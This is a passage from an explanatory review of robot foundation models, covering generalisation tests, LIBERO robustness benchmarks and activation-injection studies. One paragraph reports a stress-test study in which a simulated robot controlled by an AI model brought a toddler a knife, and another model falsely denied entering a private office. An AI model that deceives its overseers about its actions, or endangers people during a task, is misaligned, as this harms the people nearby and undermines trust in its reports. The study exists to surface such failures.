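The air-fryer result is therefore mixed evidence for compositional generalisation. π0.7 could perform each step with an appliance it had hardly encountered, but a person had to combine the steps first.

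### How new was the air fryer?

Even the individual steps may have been less new than they seem. Ai and colleagues had collected no recordings of the air-fryer task, though they note that similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of one of its robots closing an air fryer, and some data from DROID, a public collection recorded with Franka arms. The company described these examples as quite different from what the robot did in the test.

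In *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the news site The Decoder looked at the DROID clip and disagreed. The clip shows a robot arm opening the drawer of an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the sweet-potato task with a different robot and object. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a model may appear to solve a test question because a similar one was in its training data.

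Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain which tasks are unseen in such a large dataset, because a related skill may appear under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar pieces. They add that it makes little difference to a user whether a behaviour is truly new or a new mixture of old parts, as long as the robot can do the job without new recordings.

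The reply is reasonable as a definition, and requiring that no part of a task appear in the training data would be unfair. π0.7 also used a different robot from the one in the clip and needed coaching to finish the task, so it had not simply stored a complete solution. But the distinction matters for predicting how the robot will handle other appliances. It should cope with most of them if it combines general skills for handles, drawers and containers, but it may fail with an appliance that nobody recorded if its success depends on one close example.

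One could test this by removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and repeating the task with the same coaching. The experiment with the most diverse 20% of the data cannot show how much the air-fryer clips contributed, because it removed a broad range of tasks and measured the effect on others. The shirt-folding result is less open to this objection because the company controlled which of its robots had folded laundry.

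Physical Intelligence still expects its customers to need fine-tuning. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models as an online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers uploading recordings from their own robots and fine-tuning a model on them. Researchers can download the older π0 and π0.5, and activation studies have used π0.5.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

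Verbal coaching works poorly for movements that are hard to describe. A demonstration contains details that an instruction can leave out. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) points out in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how someone likes the jars arranged.

Gato's context was too short for it to learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, presented by the company Generalist in August 2026, describes a model that can do this for short tasks. The model has 30 seconds of memory for video, sensor readings and actions. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's memory, and the robot then attempts the task without any change to the model's weights.

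GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten tasks, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist also fine-tuned the model on five minutes of demonstrations per task, about 50 in all. The success rate rose to 83% after only ten updates to the weights, whereas robot models have typically needed tens of thousands to learn a new task.

Generalist had not trained the model to use demonstrations in this way. The training data consisted of continuous stretches of activity from homes, warehouses and factories, with no examples of a demonstration followed by a jump to a new attempt. Generalist suggests that because work contains many repeated cycles, a model that learns to continue them may treat the demonstration as the previous cycle. This is a guess by analogy with language models, and Generalist does not identify a mechanism inside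 the network.

GEN-1.5 can also combine demonstrations. In one test, Generalist put two recordings into the model's memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and produced the movements between them, which neither recording contained. This is compositional generalisation, but the model had more help than a written instruction gives because it had just received an example of each part. Demonstrations recorded in a simulator also worked for some tasks, even though the training data contained no simulations.

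In the most striking example, Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then took the brush away. The robot swept with a banana when given one. When given a dustpan, it got the block onto the pan, lifted the pan and tipped the block into the bowl, a different series of contacts from the one it had just learned. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing close to this use of a dustpan. Such a search can miss a similar movement with a different label, a problem Ai and colleagues also raised about their own data.

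Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. This fits the finding that ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. A few seconds of video also can't contain enough information to teach grasping from scratch. The demonstration probably indicates which existing skills to use and where, much as a prompt selected one of the tasks Gato had already learned. Unlike Gato, GEN-1.5 can select and adapt skills for tasks that nobody had defined during training. Comparing the 59% success rate with the same robot's rate when given no demonstration, or one of a different task, would show how much the demonstration contributes.

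Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and the skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

### From two arms to a whole body

Google DeepMind's 2026 models extend this kind of control to more complicated bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model that controls a whole humanoid. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelf and bends down to place it in the bin. The model can also control a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements well enough to tie knots. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes and checks the progress of each step.

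A smaller version that runs on the robot's own computer can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and joints differ greatly from those in its training data. This is the fifth test, transfer to a new embodiment with fine-tuning. RoboCat needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations to lift a gear with a new hand, but the smaller version's announcement gives no success rates, so the two can't be compared fairly.

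The update in November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model of this type, mainly improved dexterity and reliability. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reports success rates 30 to 100% higher than before, in relative terms. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some individual results in 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
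|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them in the order the line needed, with 96% success. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of attempts or the robot's speed. These figures show that the model has become good at particular jobs, including some that need contact and tools, where RT-2 had been weak, but they do not measure how well it handles a job it has never practised.

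The start-up Dream Labs goes further with transfer to new robot bodies. Its paper *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents Dream-1, which can start to control a new robot without any fine-tuning or demonstrations from that robot. This is the zero-shot form of the fifth test, which the earlier agents had either failed or not attempted. The new bodies still belong to one family, because the robots must have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers.

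### General language models as robot controllers

By late 2026, engineers could also use a general-purpose language model to control a robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), such models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task. It then works in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it has written.

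Because the scenes are new, this is a version of the second test, which uses new objects or starting positions in a practised task. The models had unusually little practice with the task and, unlike a fine-tuned policy, stored what they learned in notes and code that a person can read rather than in their weights. The notes and code show what the model wrote down from practice, but not how the model gets from a new camera image to an action.

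General models have overtaken dedicated robot policies on at least one broad ranking. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into an index, on which language models ranked first and second in November. Playground has also tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. In November, the leading policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks in those five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground also found that robots are still slow, the most capable systems cost the most to run, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

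The simulated competition RoboColiseum compared general models with dedicated policies in October. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese press report, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% overall and GPT-6 Astra 76.0%. The four general models tested beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy at physical manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold it by the handles.

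This is the same gap between concepts and movements that RT-2 had in 2023, and it may be closing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two newer studies in which Astra beat leading vision-language-action models at manipulation. Its own experiments test a different kind of transfer, from safe behaviour in text to safe behaviour when controlling a robot. The researchers gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot.

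The models almost always behaved well when given the situations in text, but in the same situations with the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Still, a model's answers in text are a poor guide to what it will do when it must interpret a room through a robot's cameras.

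## How robot models fail when the scene or the instruction changes

Most developers of vision-language-action models test them on LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm. By 2025, many models succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on it. Two groups then showed that such models often failed when an object or the camera was moved. Controlled studies in 2026 narrowed down what goes wrong.

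### How a model can score above 90%

LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations of each task. Most published scores cover four suites of ten tasks:

- *Spatial*: the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction says which bowl, such as the one next to the cookie box.
- *Object*: the arm puts a particular grocery item in a basket.
- *Goal*: the scene stays the same, but the instruction varies, for example between putting the bowl on the stove and turning the stove on.
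- *Long*: the arm does two things in a row.

The other 90 tasks mainly serve as extra training data.

Developers usually fine-tune their model on demonstrations of the same tasks they will test it on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that training and testing then share the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal. Only the starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. A model can therefore score above 90% by replaying one memorised movement per task with small corrections. The standard score shows that a model can perform many training tasks, which is the easiest of the five tests of generalisation, but it gives almost no evidence about the other four.

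### One task and its variants

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the tasks and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. They describe what happened to the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket":

| Change | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| None | Put the salad dressing in the basket |
| Alphabet soup in place of the dressing | Picked up the soup |
| Dressing removed | Closed the gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood |
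| Instruction replaced with "xxx" | Picked up the dressing, with almost the same movement |
| Dressing moved | Reached for the old position |

Reaching for the bottle's old position is a more serious failure than picking up the dressing after a meaningless instruction, because the camera shows where the bottle is. Nobody had trained the models to refuse such instructions, and picking up the dressing is a reasonable guess in a scene where that was always the task.

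When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in 0% of attempts and π0.5 in 38%. When they moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units from the usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. If the units are metres, as is normal in such simulators, 0.2 units is 20 cm, which is a large move on a table but one a person would cope with easily. In another test, a model could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

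*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) gives more detailed scores on the same benchmark. The table shows their averages over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs motor commands directly, and the last column shows Wu and colleagues' own model.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Continuous Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object looks different | 27.6 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
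| Instruction reworded | 59.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| Objects moved | 5.8 | 26.8 | 39.3 |
| Different task | 0.6 | 24.8 | 37.1 |

π0.5 scored 29% on the Goal suite with objects moved, compared with 38% in the 2025 test, and between 6% and 53% on the other suites. The exact figures therefore depend on the suite and the test run, but the pattern is stable. Wu and colleagues warn that the high scores in the first two rows may be misleading, because a model that replays a memorised movement still succeeds when someone repaints the object or rewords the instruction. Only the last two rows require a different movement.

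One robot model first computes vectors meant to describe the upcoming movement, then generates its actions from them. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network must also predict the right actions from the same vectors. This raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on moved objects and on different tasks, though the model still failed in most of these attempts.

### Cameras, starting poses and blank instructions

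Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on seven kinds of change. Three of the models illustrate the range:

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Instruction rewritten | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting changed | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
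| Background changed | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise added | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

Some of the changes moved the camera to twice its original distance or far around the scene, though the paper's abstract calls the changes "modest". The drop after a change in the arm's starting pose is more surprising, since the objects and the goal stayed the same.

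A wrist camera helps when the main camera moves, because its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the main camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. With the main camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

In 2,000 trials for each combination of changes, OpenVLA-OFT also consistently did worse than it would have if the changes had independent effects. For example, if one change preserves 80% of a model's successes and another preserves 75%, the two together would preserve 60% if their effects were independent.

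Fei and colleagues then examined why rewriting the instruction did so little harm. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its score hardly changed on the Object suite but fell sharply on the Long suite. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The models therefore seemed robust to rewording mainly because the wording had little influence on what they did. Experiments on the network's activations are needed to determine whether it still represents the instruction internally.

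To reduce these failures, Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories with varied scenes and cameras. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the result shows that varied data helps, but not that the model can handle kinds of change absent from its training data.

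Newer models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0, trained only on ordinary LIBERO data, succeeded in 80% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8%, about two points above π0.5, and in 96.2% of the tasks with changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* reports that moved cameras and large rearrangements remain unsolved. Nearly all these tests keep the original goal, so a model can do well on them without being able to pursue a new one.

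### Known skills in new combinations

A robot that fails at a new task may lack a skill, or it may have all the skills but be unable to combine them as instructed. To find out which, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, taught models every skill but only some of the combinations.

One experiment used four cubes and four plates in matching colours, which allows 16 combinations. The training data contained 50 demonstrations of each same-colour combination, such as putting the yellow cube on the yellow plate. The other 12, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate, appeared only in the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of attempts at the four trained combinations and 8.4% at the new ones. π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 scored below 3% on the new ones. The models had learned to pick up every cube and to use every plate, so a lack of those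 skills does not explain the failures.

The test is hard because following the instruction in the demonstrations always meant putting each cube on the plate of its own colour, so a network that learned to match colours made no errors on its training data. One might still have hoped that a pretrained language model would learn to follow the instruction instead.

Yang and colleagues' repair, CRAFT, creates training examples for the missing combinations without new recordings. Suppose a recording shows the arm holding the yellow cube, and CRAFT changes the instruction so that the cube should go on the green plate. Nobody recorded the right movement from this position, but other recordings show the green cube going onto the green plate. CRAFT uses them as follows:

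1. The network produces one set of vectors for the skill needed now, based on the image and instruction, and another for the scene, based on the image alone.
2. CRAFT takes the skill vectors from the example with the changed instruction and the scene vectors from a recording of the green cube approaching the green plate.
3. It trains the network to predict the movement in that recording from this mixture.

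The skill vectors for "yellow cube, green plate" have to contain the information "place it on the green plate". CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new combinations from 8.4% to 84.2%. On a real robot, it raised the number of successes from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts. When the task also included pressing one of two buttons, success on new combinations rose from 0.7% to 62.6%. CRAFT requires a fixed order of steps and a demonstration of every skill.

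Choosing demonstrations to cover every pairing of task elements can also help, even if they leave out most full combinations. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined four objects, four containers and four buttons into 64 possible tasks. They selected 16 that together include every object–container, object–button and container–button pair exactly once. A policy trained on these 16 succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48, while one trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, averaged 78.6%.

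When Wang and colleagues trained a network on only four tasks, which covered each object, container and button once, its success rate on the other tasks was 0.4%. Adding one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised that rate to 54.7%. Every combination had then appeared in training, so this is not zero-shot success. But a network trained from scratch on the same number of demonstrations did much worse, which suggests that the first network already had the skills and mostly needed to learn when to use them.

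Another approach, used by PaLM-E, gives the policy only the current step of the instruction. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this improved generalisation when the steps were independent. It could not work when the right first step depended on a later one, as when two objects had to go into different containers, because the policy never received the later part.

### Guiding the arm to the right object

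Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time. Each figure for a changed task comes from 200 attempts:

| Success rate (%) | Original tasks | New destination | New target object | Object never handled before | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 6.5 |
| π0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 0.5 |
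| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| π0.5 with ReGuide | 94.2 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |

In the "new scene" tests the instruction was the same as in training, yet three of the four unaided models almost always failed.

The models often went to the wrong place but could still handle the object once they reached it. In one experiment, a program moved the gripper close to the correct object, to a position from which the demonstrators had usually grasped it, and π0.5 then took over. π0.5 grasped the object in 95.8% of attempts, up from 64.5% without the move.

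ReGuide, the full fix, turns this into a control system without retraining the model. It locates the object named in the instruction and checks where the model's next actions would take the arm. If they lead to the wrong object or make no progress, ReGuide moves the arm to a suitable starting position and returns control to the model. It then limits the model's movements and can help finish placing the object.

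The scores in the table use exact object positions from the simulator. When ReGuide located the objects with cameras instead, π0.5's average on the changed tasks was 87.5%, compared with 94.5% with exact positions and 39.0% without ReGuide. On a real robot arm, ReGuide raised success from 15% to 90% over 100 attempts with new pairings or unseen objects.

π0.5 still contributed a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its actions after the handover with a standard "move down and close the gripper", success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. But the ability to apply a skill to a new object came largely from the object detector and the hand-written program. The repair makes the robot more general without making the network itself any more general.

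### Planning with a learned world model

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, go further and let a planner compose the movements. Their world model is a video generator that predicts what the cameras will see if the robot makes a given movement. It receives the movement as drawings of the robot's future poses, so it can use what it has learned about objects to predict the results of unfamiliar motions. The system then plans in a loop:

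1. A general vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, proposes a movement, such as carrying a can to a basket.
2. The world model generates a video of the result. If the can would hit the rim, Gemini raises the path.
3. The world model generates videos for several nearby alternatives. Gemini picks the best one, and the robot carries it out.

Where demonstrations exist, a small learned policy can take over for grasping and other close work. The comparison below includes the same planner without the predicted videos:

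| Success rate (%) | Two tasks in a row | Objects moved | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Planner without world model | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Planner with world model | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

When asked to do two tasks in a row, models such as π0.5 often finished the first and then stopped almost completely. No demonstration included the transition from the end of one task to the start of the next, but the planner can supply that transition.

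About half of the gain over π0.5 in simulation came from using a general model as a planner, and the rest came from checking its plans against predicted outcomes. On the real robot, most of the gain came from the predictions, although that test had only two tasks with 20 attempts each. The new tasks were also partly familiar, because the world model had trained on 50 exploratory attempts in simulation or ten failed attempts on the real robot, though on no expert demonstrations. Generating the videos also makes the system slow.

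### How much of the failure comes from fine-tuning?

Almost all these tests used models fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations per task in nearly identical scenes. The failures may therefore reflect the effects of fine-tuning more than what the models had learned before it.

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a version of π0 trained on 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on one more. As fine-tuning went on, the model got worse at the earlier tasks and eventually even at the new one.

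A version of π0 with much broader training was fine-tuned on a real Franka arm to wipe a whiteboard, using roughly 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a rack, using roughly 100. With ordinary fine-tuning methods, it succeeded in 70–80% of attempts in the same setting as the demonstrations, but in only 30–50% when the objects, background or camera position changed.

Their repair, RETAIN, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

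θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.10 to 0.16 ends up at 0.13. In the changed settings, the averaged model wiped the whiteboard in almost 80% of attempts and racked the plates in more than 60%. It also matched the original model on 44 other tasks. Averaging adds no demonstrations, so the pretrained model already had at least part of the missing robustness, and ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed it. Yadav and colleagues chose α using one changed scene but tested the averaged model on two others.

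For RETAIN to work, the pretrained model must already be robust. RETAIN helped more when that model had trained on more data, and less in LIBERO, where it had seen only about 5,300 trajectories. LIBERO results are therefore a poor guide to how a broadly trained model will behave after careful fine-tuning.

Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the pretrained network does not always prevent these failures. In the cube experiment, Yang and colleagues also tried freezing the vision-language model and training only the action expert. This raised π0.5's success rate on new combinations from 8.4% to 21.1%, and a method that makes only limited changes to the vision-language model raised it to 46.3%. Neither method got π0 or GR00T above 3%. The action expert can evidently learn a shortcut from narrow demonstrations even when the vision-language model is intact.

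*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) also found that policies adapted with very little data kept the robustness to changes in images and wording that they had gained in pretraining. But they needed broader demonstrations or practice when a changed starting situation required new behaviour. This matches the distinction Gao and colleagues drew between visual, semantic and behavioural changes.

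Tests of pretrained models without task-specific fine-tuning avoid the problem, but developers often run them themselves, as with π0.7's reversed-habit tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent evaluation on real robots, in which people at seven universities set up scenes and tasks of their choice on the same type of Franka arm. They ran two policies in turn without knowing which was which, scored both and chose the better one. The study made 612 such comparisons across seven policies. This design makes it difficult for a developer to tune a model to the test, and the scenes are far more varied than LIBERO's. But the method mainly ranks policies. It cannot isolate the effect of a moved camera or a new instruction, as the simulated tests can, because evaluators change many things at once between scenes.

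## What happens when a robot model's activations are replaced

In the perturbed LIBERO tests, robot models often reached for the place where an object used to stand. The arm's behaviour alone does not show whether the network failed to find the object in the camera image or found it and moved to the old place anyway. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for the cause inside the networks in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They ran more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all in simulation, with five vision-language-action models (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and ACT, a small robot policy that takes no instruction.

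### Playing back one task during another

Their main experiment uses activation injection, which is activation patching continued through a whole episode. Bloom had used patching on single decisions in MemoryDT. For π0.5, injection works as follows:

1. The robot does task A, and a program records the activations in the action expert at every time step.
2. The robot starts task B, with B's instruction and B's camera images.
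3. At each step, the program replaces the output of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the recording from the same step of task A. It does this at all 50 positions that hold the coming actions.
4. The network converts the result into motor commands, and the arm moves.

Suppose task A is picking up a bottle and task B is picking up a bowl. If the recorded activations represent "pick up the bottle" in a general form, the robot should look for the bottle in the new scene. If they represent one particular movement, the arm should repeat its path from task A even if the bottle is somewhere else.

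### Measuring which task the robot followed

Grant and colleagues compared the robot's actions with those from normal runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

Here a is the action after injection, and a_A and a_B are the actions from the normal runs. The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction, 0 for actions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the injected robot's action has a cosine of 0.8 with A's and 0.3 with B's, Δ is 0.5, which counts as an override by task A. A difference of 0.05 or less counts as a tie, and the main measure leaves ties out:

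override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

Leaving out ties can change the override rate a lot. If 40 of 100 comparisons favour A, none favour B and 60 are ties, the rate is 100%. X-VLA's results are close to this example.

| Model | Override rate without ties | With ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
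| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

GR00T's 6.7% was measured from the gripper's velocity instead of the full action, so it is not directly comparable with the 57.0%. SmolVLA's measure has no ties. ACT scored 0% because the injection did not change its output, so its score is not evidence about models without language.

The average rates for GR00T and SmolVLA are close to 50%. Injecting random vectors of the same size into π0.5 gave a rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes. The GR00T and SmolVLA averages each combine very different results. SmolVLA's rate was 78.6% with injection into its action expert and 25.6% with injection into its vision-language model. GR00T's ranged from 33.3% on LIBERO's Long suite to 85.6% on its Goal suite.

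In 99.6% of episodes, π0.5's actions were more like task A's than task B's. This is a clear result, but the paper's summary overstates it by saying that the model reproduces A's trajectory. In a separate set of 35 injected episodes, the average cosine similarity with A's actions was 0.55, well below the 1 expected of an exact copy. In a comparison of whole paths that allowed for differences in timing, 87% of 338 episodes were closer to A.

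### The same experiment on a real arm

Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 76.2% of normal attempts. They recorded its activations while the arm stacked a grey block on a blue one, and injected them while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm stacked the blocks in all 26 attempts. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts, and the failures began with a poor grasp of the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the task that contradicted its instruction, and with random vectors injected, it did so once in 48 attempts.

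In the last experiment, the researchers moved the object that the arm had handled in the recording by 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activations injected, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts. It closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there, and then released at the recorded position. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

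### Do the activations encode fixed coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace. They propose that this is why the models fail on perturbed LIBERO tasks.

The injection experiments do not establish this, because replacing the last layers almost guarantees a replay. After the last layer, π0.5 only converts the activations into a movement. The camera images and the instruction can affect that movement only through activations that the program has overwritten. The paper's appendix confirms that the replacement gives exactly the action from task A, provided flow matching also starts from the same random numbers.

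Those starting numbers probably explain why the simulated copies were imperfect. In the earlier flow matching example, the recorded movement was 3, the noise was −1 and the direction from the noise to the movement was 4. If a new run starts from a noise value of 0.5 and follows the recorded direction, it ends at 4.5 instead of 3. The simulated runs had random offsets like this one. The team removed these offsets on the real arm by reusing the recorded noise.

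Playing back recorded motor commands could produce the same 50 results, since the robot would also miss an object that someone had moved. Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object when given the matching instruction, so it could use the camera to adjust its movement, at least over that distance.

Several of the other checks have the same weakness:

- *Less training data.* Fine-tuning on 168 demonstrations instead of 1,693 left the override rate at 54 out of 54. One would expect no change if the replacement determines the action whatever the network has learned.
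- *Shuffled recordings.* When the team played the recorded steps in random order, 70% to 87% of episodes still counted as overrides. A shuffled recording is not a coherent movement, so the measure partly reflects a general tendency to move in A's direction.
- *Shared scenes.* Of π0.5's 1,968 simulated episodes, 1,614 came from the Goal suite, where all ten tasks use one scene. Task A's objects are in the same places during task B, so a general goal and a fixed path would produce the same movement.

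The live scene has more influence when the activations are only partly replaced. When the team mixed 25% recorded activations with 75% live ones, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A. With an equal mixture, 34 did. However, the team mixed at two consecutive layers, so in the equal mixture the live signal from the earlier layers ended up with only about a quarter of the weight.

The models had also learned only a few tasks. Yadav and colleagues found with π0 that narrow fine-tuning can suppress a pretrained model's abilities, so even a better test on these models would not show how π0.5 represents positions before fine-tuning. The experiment with fewer demonstrations did not change how varied they were. Grant and colleagues predict that more diverse training will make overrides rarer, but replacing the last layers' activations would probably override even a model that generalises well.

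Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to how its vision-language model and action expert exchange information. But the rate may also be lower because they used a weaker intervention on SmolVLA. Because of SmolVLA's code, they could replace only each layer's MLP output and had to leave the rest of the residual stream intact.

### Blocking the two routes from instruction to action

A fairer test leaves the network free to respond to the new scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six models. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, the gripper closed almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. π0.5 usually did the same, but by a strict count it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.

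In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action by two routes. On the visual route, the positions holding image patches draw on the instruction, and the action positions then draw on the image patches. On the direct route, the action positions attend to the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time without changing the image or the instruction:

| | Episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
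|---|---|
| Both routes open | 29 of 200 |
| Visual route blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 therefore does locate the named object in the current image, and this affects where the arm goes. But the words also pull the arm directly towards the object's place in the training data, and that pull usually wins. With the objects in their usual places, the model still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, because both routes lead to the same spot.

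This supports part of Grant and colleagues' conclusion, because the fine-tuned model has linked object names to fixed places. But it contradicts the stronger reading that the model only replays memorised movements. General damage from blocking attention could explain the drop to 0 but is unlikely to explain the rise to 64. The arm still missed the moved object in most episodes when the direct route was blocked, so that route is not the only cause of failure.

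### What the models do with an instruction

Grant and colleagues also tested how much the models depend on language by giving them an empty instruction:

| Success rate, normal → empty instruction | Object suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0% |
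| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | Not reported |

In the Object suite, the models can identify the task from the camera image alone, but in the Goal suite they need an instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models need language mainly when the scene doesn't show which task to do.

That describes OpenVLA-OFT well, but π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes in the Object suite, and SmolVLA lost all of its. SmolVLA needs a proper instruction even where the picture identifies the task. An empty instruction is also an unusual input, which may have caused some failures that missing information did not.

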